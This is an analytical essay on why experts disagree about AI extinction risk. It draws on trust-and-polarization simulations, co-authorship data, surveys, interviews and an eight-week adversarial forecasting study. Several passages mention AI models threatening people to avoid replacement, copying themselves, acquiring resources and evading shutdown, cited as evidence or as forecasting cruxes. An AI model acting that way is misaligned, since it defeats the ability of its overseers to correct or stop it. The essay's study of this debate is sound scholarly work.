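Few prominent people in the AI dispute are in a bubble, because they argue with each other in public. An echo chamber is a more serious risk, since both sides have explanations that can discredit criticism before anyone hears it. A sceptic who believes that warnings are marketing can treat each new warning as more marketing, and a theorist who believes that critics are in denial can treat each new criticism as more denial. Someone who holds such an explanation should expect criticism if it is true, but she should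 expect about as much if it is false, because people who disagree with her will criticize her anyway. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and hearing the criticism should hardly increase her confidence in the explanation.

The four tests won't free everyone from an echo chamber. A member can state a neutral ground, such as an opponent's salary, and sincerely believe it is relevant. She is most likely to struggle when she has to apply it to her own side, since her leaders are probably paid as well, but she may have learned an explanation for that.

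In another article, Nguyen argued that some subjects are "cognitive islands", where you need good judgement to recognize who has good judgement. A person who knows nothing about engines can still tell whether a mechanic has fixed her car, but she has no such check on a moral adviser. If her moral sense is poor, she will tend to choose advisers with the same faults, and their agreement will make her more confident. Extinction is partly a cognitive island, because nobody can compare forecasts of it with the outcome and then choose a better forecaster. Elga's view carries a similar danger. He accepts that in practice it means deferring most to people who already share one's views on related matters, and in models, communities that do this can split into camps.

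Nguyen's remedy is a "social epistemic reboot", in which the person temporarily suspends her beliefs about who is trustworthy and starts again, trusting everyone equally at first. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading white nationalist family in the United States and publicly promoted the movement. At college, a Jewish student invited Black to Shabbat dinners, and over time Black came to trust the people there. Arguments against the movement became effective only after that, and Black eventually renounced it.

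A reboot is a lot to ask of someone who merely disagrees about AI. Opponents can often look for a smaller question within the larger one, which is easier. Ann and Beth disagree about the age at which humans begin to feel pain, among other things, but they might agree on how to investigate it even if they agree on little else about abortion. A theorist and a sceptic could likewise agree in advance on a test of whether a model resists being switched off, and on what each result would mean. They would still have to decide how far the result applies to a much more capable machine.

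## What happens to communities that trust by agreement

When everyone in a research field gives less weight to people who disagree with them, the whole field may fail to learn from evidence it already has. Philosophers have used computer simulations to study agreement-weighted trust, in which people trust a source more the closer its beliefs are to their own.

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) begins with a real dispute about Lyme disease. Most doctors, including Allen Steere, who first identified the disease, think that a short course of antibiotics clears the infection and that any lingering symptoms have other causes. A minority think that the infection can persist and needs long treatment. Doctors in both camps seem to want to help patients and can read the same studies. But the majority think the minority are quacks, and the minority think that industry money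 has swayed Steere's side. After decades of research, the two camps are no closer to agreeing.

### How the model works

The simulation can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time and that treatment B is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better, but they don't know that. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. In every round, doctors whose confidence is above 50% give B to a fixed number of patients, the others use A, and everyone sees all the results. Because A's success rate is already known, doctors who use it learn nothing new from their own patients and can learn about B only from colleagues who use B.

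If the doctors take each other's results at face value, they always end up agreeing, usually on B. Occasionally a run of unlucky results leads everyone to give up on B, and they never discover their mistake because nobody is testing B any more.

O'Connor and Weatherall then added distrust. Suppose that Ian reports a result to Jill. She updates her opinion with a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence:

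P_f(H) = P_i(H|E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H|not E) × P_f(not E)

H is the claim that B is better, and E is the result that Ian reports. The subscripts *i* and *f* stand for Jill's initial and final opinions. P_i(H|E) is the confidence she would have in H if she were certain of the result, and P_i(H|not E) is the confidence she would have if she were certain that it hadn't happened. P_f(E) is how strongly she believes the report, and P_f(not E) is 1 minus that. A second formula determines how strongly she believes it:

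P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − P_i(E))

Here *d* is the gap between Jill's confidence in H and Ian's, P_i(E) is the probability she gave to such a result before he reported it, and *m* sets how quickly distrust grows with disagreement. If they agree exactly, *d* is 0 and she is certain of his result. Once *d* × *m* reaches 1, her probability for the result stays at P_i(E), so she is ignoring him.

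When the two formulas are combined, Jill moves a fraction 1 − *d* × *m* of the distance she would move if she fully trusted the report. If *d* × *m* is above 1, she doesn't move at all.

Suppose that B works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse, that *m* is 2, and that Jill is 40% confident in B. Ian reports that B worked for seven of his ten patients. If she fully trusted him, she would move to 77%. Instead, the same report moves her less the further his confidence in B is from hers. If Ian is 55% confident, the gap is 0.15, so she moves 70% of the way and reaches 66%. If he is 85% confident, the gap is 0.45, and she moves only a tenth of the way, to 44%. If he is 95% confident, she ignores him and stays at 40%.

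In a harsher version, which O'Connor and Weatherall call "anti-updating", Jill treats a report from someone who disagrees strongly as a reason to believe the opposite. If a doctor who is 95% confident reported the same seven successes, Jill's confidence would fall from 40% to 36%.

### When the community splits

This rule can widen a gap even while everyone is moving towards the truth. Suppose Ian starts at 60% and Jill at 30%, with *m* still at 2. After Ian gets seven successes in ten, he rises to 88% and she rises to 45%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 43. If he gets seven successes in the next ten, she just passes 50%. She then starts using B herself, and she fully trusts her own results.

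If Jill had started at 25%, Ian's first report would have taken her only to 36%. She would then be 52 points below him and would stop listening. He could cure hundreds more patients without changing her mind. A five-point difference at the start can therefore determine whether she ever finds out that B is better.

O'Connor and Weatherall ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of 2 to 20 doctors, success rates for B from 50.1% to 80%, 1 to 100 patients per doctor in each round, and values of *m* from 0 to 3. Of the runs in which doctors ignored distant colleagues, 40% ended with everyone correctly preferring B, 10% with everyone wrongly preferring A, and 50% with a lasting split. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings chosen. They also counted a run as split if even one doctor held out.

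A split can last only if *m* is above 1. Doctors who come to believe in B end up more than 99% confident, so one can work out which sceptics they can no longer influence.

| Value of *m* | Gap at which a doctor stops listening | Who ignores a colleague at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 points | Nobody |
| 1.1 | 91 points | Doctors below about 8% |
| 1.5 | 67 points | Doctors below about 32% |
| 2 | 50 points | Doctors below 49% |
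| 3 | 33 points | Everyone who doubts B |

More distrust led to more splits and left a larger share of doctors with the false belief. Anti-updating usually made both problems worse. Larger communities split slightly more often, because they were more likely to include a stubborn sceptic. Splits were less common when B was much better than A, since strong results can convince people before they stop listening.

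When *m* was exactly 1, the doctors always agreed in the end, but they typically took two or three times as long as doctors who trusted each other fully. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried other formulas for how trust falls with disagreement. The results were similar as long as people whose beliefs were far enough apart ignored each other entirely. If sceptics always gave the other side's reports at least a little weight, no split was permanent, though some could last a very long time. This suggests that the size of a discount matters as well as its ground. A sceptic about AI risk can still learn from Hinton eventually if he gives him a tenth of the weight he would give a peer, but not if he gives him none.

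The rule is flawed because its result depends on the order of the evidence. Suppose Jill is at 50%, and two colleagues who stay at 60% report results that should cancel out, seven successes in ten and three in ten. She ends up at 52% if she hears the good result first but at 33% if she hears the bad one first, because the bad result moves her further from both colleagues and she then discounts the good one more heavily. A careful reasoner would reach the same belief in either order, as in the earlier calculation that revised a claim and a speaker's reliability together. O'Connor and Weatherall don't claim the rule is fully rational, but they call it a reasonable shortcut because nobody can observe reliability directly and people naturally judge others by whether they seem to have reached the right answers.

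The model does not show that sceptics about AI risk are wrong. The doctors who doubt B are wrong because O'Connor and Weatherall made B the better treatment. They also gave the believers honest results that, on average, point towards the truth. Nobody can test the extinction question this way, and both sides of the AI dispute produce evidence and arguments.

### How unrelated beliefs become bundled

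People who disagree about one thing often disagree about other, seemingly unrelated things. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extended the model to see whether distrust alone could produce this pattern.

Each doctor now has to solve two unrelated problems, and decides whom to trust by comparing opinions on both. The distance *d* between two doctors is the straight-line distance between them on a graph with one opinion on each axis, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between their opinions on the two problems.

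Suppose Jill is at 40% and Ian at 60% on the first question, but she is at 90% and he is at 10% on the second. If she considered only the first question, the gap would be 0.2, and with *m* at 2 she would move 60% as far as his evidence warrants. But the combined distance across both questions is about 0.82, so she ignores him, rejecting his data on the first question almost entirely because of his opinion on the second.

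In one version, half the community starts out certain of one answer to the first question and the other half is certain of the opposite. They then form opinions on the second question. At every setting Weatherall and O'Connor tried, when the community split on the second question, the new division followed the old one more closely than it would have by chance. Which camp took which side varied between runs. Since first opinions never change in this version, they could equally stand for membership in a political party or any other label people use to decide whom to trust.

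The same thing happened when doctors formed both opinions at once and, usually less strongly, when there were three questions. At high levels of distrust, the communities split into four camps, one for each combination of answers to two questions, and the members of each camp distrusted everyone outside it. Again, as distrust increased, fewer doctors ended up with true beliefs, and in runs that ended in a split, the share who were wrong approached half.

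Opinions on separate questions about AI also tend to go together. Gebru and Bender, for example, object both to data theft and to talk of an AI apocalypse, though neither objection depends on the other. Severin Field's survey found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters. People who trust each other's judgement on one of these questions may have adopted each other's views on the rest.

But other bundles of opinions hold together for good reasons, as when someone who rejects instrumental convergence also sees no need for a slowdown. Shared values or a shared employer could also explain why opinions go together. Weatherall and O'Connor describe their work as "how possibly" modelling, which looks for the minimal conditions that could produce a pattern. They don't deny that real factions may have a common cause.

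Researchers could investigate this by comparing communities that have little contact with each other. If trust alone created the bundles, the combinations of opinions should differ from place to place, as they did from run to run. If the same opinions go together everywhere, a logical connection or a common cause is more likely. Suitable communities would be hard to find, because AI researchers around the world read the same papers and follow the same arguments online.

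The bundling also depends on how people combine their disagreements. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people could instead judge a source by the question on which they disagree with it least. Jill would then use the gap of 0.2 and learn from Ian after all. Under that rule, every additional topic gives opponents another possible reason to trust each other.

### Splitting without distrust

A community can also split when everyone trusts everyone else's data. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, studied doctors who believe all the evidence they see but like to do what their colleagues do. Each doctor has a limited circle of contacts and gives treatment A this value:

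*k* × (*a* − *b*) + expected success of A

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of contacts who used A and B in the last round, and *k* is the strength of the wish to conform. The value of B is calculated in the same way, and the doctor uses whichever treatment scores higher.

Imagine two groups of six doctors in which everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and a single friendship connects the two groups. One group uses A and the other uses B. The doctor in the A group with a friend in the other sees that friend's results and learns that B works 55% of the time and A 50%. But five of her contacts use A and only one uses B. If *k* is above 0.00625, she keeps using A, and because she never tries B, the rest of her group never see any results from it.

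Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to the introduction of smallpox inoculation in England in the early 1700s. Charles Maitland, a physician, had overseen the successful inoculation of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's son in Turkey, but he hesitated to perform the procedure in front of his English colleagues.

Communities of two tight groups joined by one link split in 25% to 50% of runs when the wish to conform was strong enough. Communities where everyone knew everyone else never split permanently, but they could all conform to the worse treatment. In randomly connected groups of ten doctors, with B working 55% of the time, 96% of runs without conformity ended with everyone correctly preferring B. With conformity at *k* = 0.1, everyone used B in only 55% of runs and everyone used A in 44%. With much stronger conformity, all ten doctors used the same treatment in 99% of runs, but all ten believed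 it was the better one in only about 16% of runs.

The two kinds of split need different remedies. In the distrust model, everyone already sees everyone else's results, so bringing the two sides together would achieve little. In the conformity model, an extra friendship or two between the groups, or a few people willing to experiment, might be enough.

An anonymous survey could help distinguish conformity from distrust. If people are conforming, their private opinions should be more mixed than their public ones, whereas people who distrust the other side should disagree with it in private too. Coxon claims that executives sound measured in public and express fear in private. If he is right, that would fit conformity, but worries about lawyers and investors could also explain it.

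People can trust each other completely, feel no pressure to conform, and still move apart because they interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose two people each give a serious AI risk a 10% probability, then read about five independent experiments in which a model threatened someone to avoid being replaced. One thinks each result is 1.5 times as likely if the risk is real. The other thinks the models were only playing a role and that the results are equally likely either way. After five experiments, the first person is at 46% and the second is still at 10%, though neither has discounted the other or the researchers.

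### When ignoring people helps

All the doctors in these models are honest and equally competent, so ignoring any of them throws away good evidence. Real sources, though, can be biased or incompetent. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that was supposed to investigate the health effects of smoking but spread misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall accept that scientists were better off discounting such a source.

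A 2015 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner includes a biased agent that tests only the worse option and reports inflated success rates. The other agents can give less weight to a colleague whose results look very unlikely given what they already believe. This greatly improved their beliefs, although the biased agent had already influenced some of them, who found its results plausible. In a 2017 model by Jeffrey Barrett and colleagues, agents of differing ability learned whom to consult from the results of past consultations, and they often became very successful.

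A little distrust may help even among honest people. In the model with two questions, Weatherall and O'Connor found that the share of true beliefs rose slightly when they raised *m* from zero to the highest level at which everyone still influenced everyone else. They think this is because slower learning stops a community from settling too quickly on a mistake.

The models don't show that people should trust everyone equally, only that the reason for distrusting someone matters. A doctor who distrusts a colleague because his data keep differing from most other people's has a reason that doesn't depend on her own opinion of the treatment. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that this harder method might catch bad sources without splitting the community. It would still lead people to distrust a lone researcher who was right when most others were wrong, as Semmelweis was about doctors washing their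 hands.

Another suggestion is to ask neutral researchers to review the evidence on Lyme disease, in the hope that both camps would trust people whose views were closer to their own. This might work because, with *m* at 2 in the formula, a doctor at 25% ignores a colleague at 99%, but a reviewer at 70% is close enough to influence both. The sceptic would move 10% as far as the reviewer's evidence warranted, and the believer 42% as far. On this reasoning, the best person to review the evidence on AI risk might be someone with a middling estimate, even if more eminent people were available at either extreme.

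### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides real data on the separation between two fields of AI research. AI safety is mostly about making capable systems reliable and controllable, and includes work on existential risk. AI ethics is about fairness, accountability and the harms AI already causes. The two fields have a history of criticizing each other. People in ethics make Gebru's charge of distraction, while people in safety say that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

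Roytburg and Miller collected papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant ones. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. They then mapped which of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had written together.

The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. If two equal groups had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%. Removing the 200 best-connected authors from the map raised the share to 89.7%. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

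Other results make the gap look smaller. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within the same five steps, so ethics authors were slightly harder to connect to each other than to safety authors. At seven steps, the separation was no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize how few people link the two fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the fields. But the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few people in any such network have very many co-authors. And 51% of the authors on the map had a mixed record, which doesn't suggest two completely separate groups.

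We also can't learn much from the study about the dispute over extinction, because its categories describe what people work on rather than what they believe. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules) and "explainability". Someone who works on these may think talk of extinction is absurd, and someone who works on bias may be very worried about it.

Co-authorship doesn't measure trust either. Heart surgeons seldom write papers with tax lawyers, but that doesn't mean they distrust them. People usually write with colleagues who share their methods, funding and department, and they may read and believe work by people they never write with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture this kind of influence. They still conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, which is plausible but goes beyond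 their data. The joint conferences they recommend would help more if researchers in the two fields rarely meet than if they meet but don't believe each other.

An experiment could measure trust directly. In a 2019 study that Weatherall and O'Connor cite, Joseph Marks and colleagues found that people were less likely to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they thought that person had different political beliefs. Researchers could adapt this to AI by showing people on both sides the same result and randomly telling them that it came from someone who shares their view of extinction or someone who rejects it. If people believed the result less when it came from an opponent, that would show agreement-weighted trust, and the size of the difference would roughly indicate how close the dispute is to the point at which the simulated communities split.

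## Whether missing knowledge explains the disagreement

If people disagree about AI risk because one side lacks knowledge that the other has, teaching it to them should narrow the gap, but it should change little if they distrust each other or start from different assumptions. Researchers have tried lessons ranging from a five-minute reading to two months of paid argument. Most of this work tests the theorists' charge that sceptics don't know the argument for AI risk, and much less of it tests the practitioners' charge that people worried about it don't know machine learning.

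### What AI experts have heard of

Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked or published in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading conference. He got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The possible answers were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well".

| Term | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it or only heard of it |
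|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures that learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend on each other | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples | 43% |
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
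| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Giving AI the aims people would have if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The 21% are the people who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the remaining 16% must have known a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, and the true figure is probably higher, because the 63% includes people who recognized only the name. Field doesn't report how many had never heard of it.

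People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, although anyone who trains models in the usual way is doing something close to it. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Less than half that number knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well.

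### Tools and agents

Field also asked people to rate nine statements about AI risk from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. One, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", includes the views that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", includes the views that drives for self-preservation will emerge and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. He based the clusters on correlations between answers, so they show which opinions tend to go together, but people don't necessarily divide into two camps.

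The bundles also included preferences. People who wanted AI to surpass the best human scientists soon rated the statement that we can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build such AI rated it 1.8. Someone's belief that the technology is controllable might lead her to want it soon, or her preference might shape the belief.

The least concerned people were the least familiar with the safety terms. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence" that well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of everyone else.

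If knowing the terms caused all of these differences, teaching everyone about scalable oversight would cut agreement with the off-switch statement from 35% to 15%, but teaching everyone about instrumental convergence would cut agreement with the tool statement only from 37% to 29%. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

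The real effect of teaching is probably smaller, since people who already worry are more likely to learn the vocabulary. Safety researchers are the obvious example, and most of those in the survey came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research. He puts them at 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten of the 111. But every average rating he gives for them is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7 and 1.57 is 11/7), so probably only seven rated the statements.

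The seven safety researchers' ratings add up to 9, so they can't include a 4. This means none of the seven agreed that we can always turn AI off. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, about four of the other 19 agreed. That is about 21%, still well below 41%, so safety researchers alone don't explain the difference.

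Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But one of his own results points to another source, doubt about what existing methods can achieve. Safety researchers gave an average rating of 3.57 to the statement that existing methods can produce AI that surpasses the best scientists, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. An engineer who thinks current methods will stall has a reason not to worry, even if they know the vocabulary of AI safety.

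The survey gives the practitioners' charge even less support. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. But the difference was small, and Markov random fields have little to do with how today's chatbots work, so learning about them seems unlikely to make anyone less afraid of AI.

Many respondents were also less divided than the two clusters suggest. 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

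### Short lessons

Correlations can't show whether teaching changes minds, so Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned each person one of four short passages to read, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and one from an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of several technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, served as a comparison because it didn't mention extinction.

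People became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects. However, only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage. Even if their ratings before and after reading were closely correlated (at 0.8, say), an experiment of this size would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, so the results rule out a large average effect but not a modest one.

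The comments suggest that some people understood what they read and rejected it. One reader objected to extrapolating from a trend, pointing out that the same method, applied to computer chips, would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest length that makes sense in physics. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A definition of instrumental convergence would not answer either objection.

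Vael Gates had tried a longer lesson in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, by interviewing 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. According to *Interviews*, which collects the results, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. (Field later drew his nine statements from objections in 42 of the transcripts.)

Gates asked each researcher about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 97, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, and 30 of those had not heard of AI alignment before. Those who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument. Researchers who rejected it often said that developers would test systems before releasing them, or would not design objectives that caused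 such problems. LeCun made much the same reply to Russell in 2019, after years of discussing the subject, so learning more does not necessarily change a sceptic's reasons.

When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to persuade sceptics by talking to them, but there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could be small. In 2022, 22% of the researchers thought people would never build advanced AI, most often because they couldn't see how the systems of the time would lead to it. Those systems are long out of date, so the interviews are now mainly of historical interest.

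*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of a Harvard audience in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case for extinction risk from AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then discussed it with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

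| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two experts changed their estimates, so the fall in the bottom row could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern fits the idea that newcomers learned something others already knew. But before the event, people who knew more about the subject were no more worried than those who knew less. If the newcomers had lacked the knowledge that causes worry, they should have started with lower estimates.

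Newcomers may have less settled opinions, so that any good speaker can change them. Holding the same event with a sceptic as the speaker would test this. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would reflect the power of a lecture rather than what informed people believe. Those who had known only a little also became much more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after hearing mainly one side for an hour. The study had no comparison group, people answered immediately after the talk, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the paper's two authors.

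### Eight weeks of argument

If a sceptic is unconvinced after reading a short passage or spending one evening on the arguments, opponents can always say that wasn't enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study that gave 22 people eight weeks to consider the arguments, in April and May 2023. The researchers, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to know why an earlier forecasting tournament had failed to bring experts and superforecasters closer together. Some critics had said that the superforecasters never properly understood the arguments for worrying about AI.

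Eleven of the 22 participants, nine superforecasters and two specialists, were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in that tournament. The other 11 were researchers who knew about AI, including safety researchers, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organizers found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

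The sceptics began by reading a series of essays arguing for taking advanced AI seriously, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum and, every two weeks, had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they were asked to summarize each other's views and look for questions that might settle the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, which is good evidence that the sceptics made an effort.

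The two groups' estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold. If the groups had accepted each other as peers and settled on the geometric average of their starting figures, both would have ended near 1.6%.

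Even these changes had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had responded to AI better than they expected in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another sceptic's estimate rose only because of a corrected typing error.

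Scholars in other fields report more change in beliefs after working with an opponent, though seldom a complete change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% said that such a project had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said that it hadn't, and about 41% gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated.

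### Whether they understood each other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned gave nearly the same list when they described the sceptics' case. For the concerned side's case, the sceptics listed faster progress than expected, the technical difficulty of alignment, and competition that might make developers careless. They also listed instrumental convergence, the idea that people most often accuse sceptics of missing.

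One sceptic, given the alias Blake, wrote his summary as an opponent of the sceptics would. In that role he complained of their "smug dismissiveness" and said they had given no convincing reason to ignore instrumental convergence, but his own estimate of the probability of extinction remained low.

The match wasn't perfect. The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned to say that a good reason for worry was the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. This may reflect a small misunderstanding, or the sceptics may just find that argument the most persuasive.

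The researchers judged the summaries themselves, knowing who had written them. They didn't ask participants directly whether their opponents had understood them, though some volunteered that their opponents had not. Six of the concerned were satisfied with the sceptics as a group and three were dissatisfied, while seven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned and one was dissatisfied. An opponent who insists that real understanding takes more than an accurate summary could still say that the sceptics lacked it. But he would need some sign of that understanding other than agreement with him, or his reason for discounting their view would be circular.

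### Questions that might settle it

Even if both sides understood the arguments, they might have disagreed about what AI would do in the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, people estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

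One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned put the chance at 25% and the sceptics at 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap over AI risk between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

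Arithmetic partly explains why a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot expect to be persuaded easily, even if this looks like stubbornness. If she thought there was a 20% chance that new evidence would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate today would already have to be at least 0.2% (20% of 1%). She can be open to evidence and still think it very unlikely that evidence this strong will appear.

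The 5% figure also applies to one question at a time. Participants didn't say what they would think if several surprising things happened together, which might narrow their disagreement much more.

The table gives each group's median estimate of existential catastrophe, depending on the answers to four of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
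|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |

Judging by the answers, the third question was about alignment researchers becoming less worried and the fourth was about superforecasters becoming more worried. The sceptics expected to learn more from the superforecaster question than from any other. Among the questions due by 2030, the concerned expected to learn most from the one about alignment researchers, which would not change the median sceptic's view at all.

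The researchers think that participants probably weren't just trusting people who agreed with them, although the pattern looks like that. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes her mind, she has probably seen surprising new evidence. The sceptics' indifference to alignment researchers can also be explained without bias, because someone whose estimate is already 0.1% has little reason to lower it when a worried person becomes less worried. The concerned participants would give some weight to the superforecasters' views, since their estimate would be 28% if the superforecasters became more worried and about 17% if they didn't.

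Several questions that people often argue about turned out to be useless as cruxes. For example, the median person on either side would not change their estimate of extinction risk after learning whether AI had sped up economic growth in the United States by 2030.

### What kept them apart

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates of the risk suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. That is close to the first step of the core argument, which LeCun and many other sceptics contest. Some sceptics in the study added that AI would still need physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would require people.

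They disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues list four questions among the key sources of the disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be hard for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The two groups differed especially widely on timing. The concerned gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. People could accept such a change willingly, so these dates aren't forecasts of disaster. The two groups were closer on the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. These outcomes included extinction,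 the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being.

A sceptic with these views thinks the danger is real, but that it mostly lies after 2100 and will more often stop short of extinction. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their final estimate for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

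Behind the four questions, the researchers found differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the fact that a more intelligent species has often wiped out others when it arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Both observations are true, and each group knew about the other's. They disagreed about which is the better guide to a technology that doesn't exist yet, and it isn't obvious that more facts about mammals or economic history would settle that.

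The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. This supports the suspicion that many sceptics reject this kind of argument, not just a particular premise. It also explains why demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than a better theoretical argument.

### Who was in the room

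The participants weren't typical of either side. The researchers tried to recruit people who disagreed strongly rather than people with middling views, who might have been easier to persuade. Some first estimates were still closer together than planned (the highest among the sceptics was 3% and the lowest among the concerned was 4%). The researchers also chose people who explained their views well and seemed cooperative, and paid them by the hour. This makes the study a good test of whether calm, able people can disagree after understanding each other, and its results show that they can. The results don't show that most sceptics understand the argument as well as these 11 came to.

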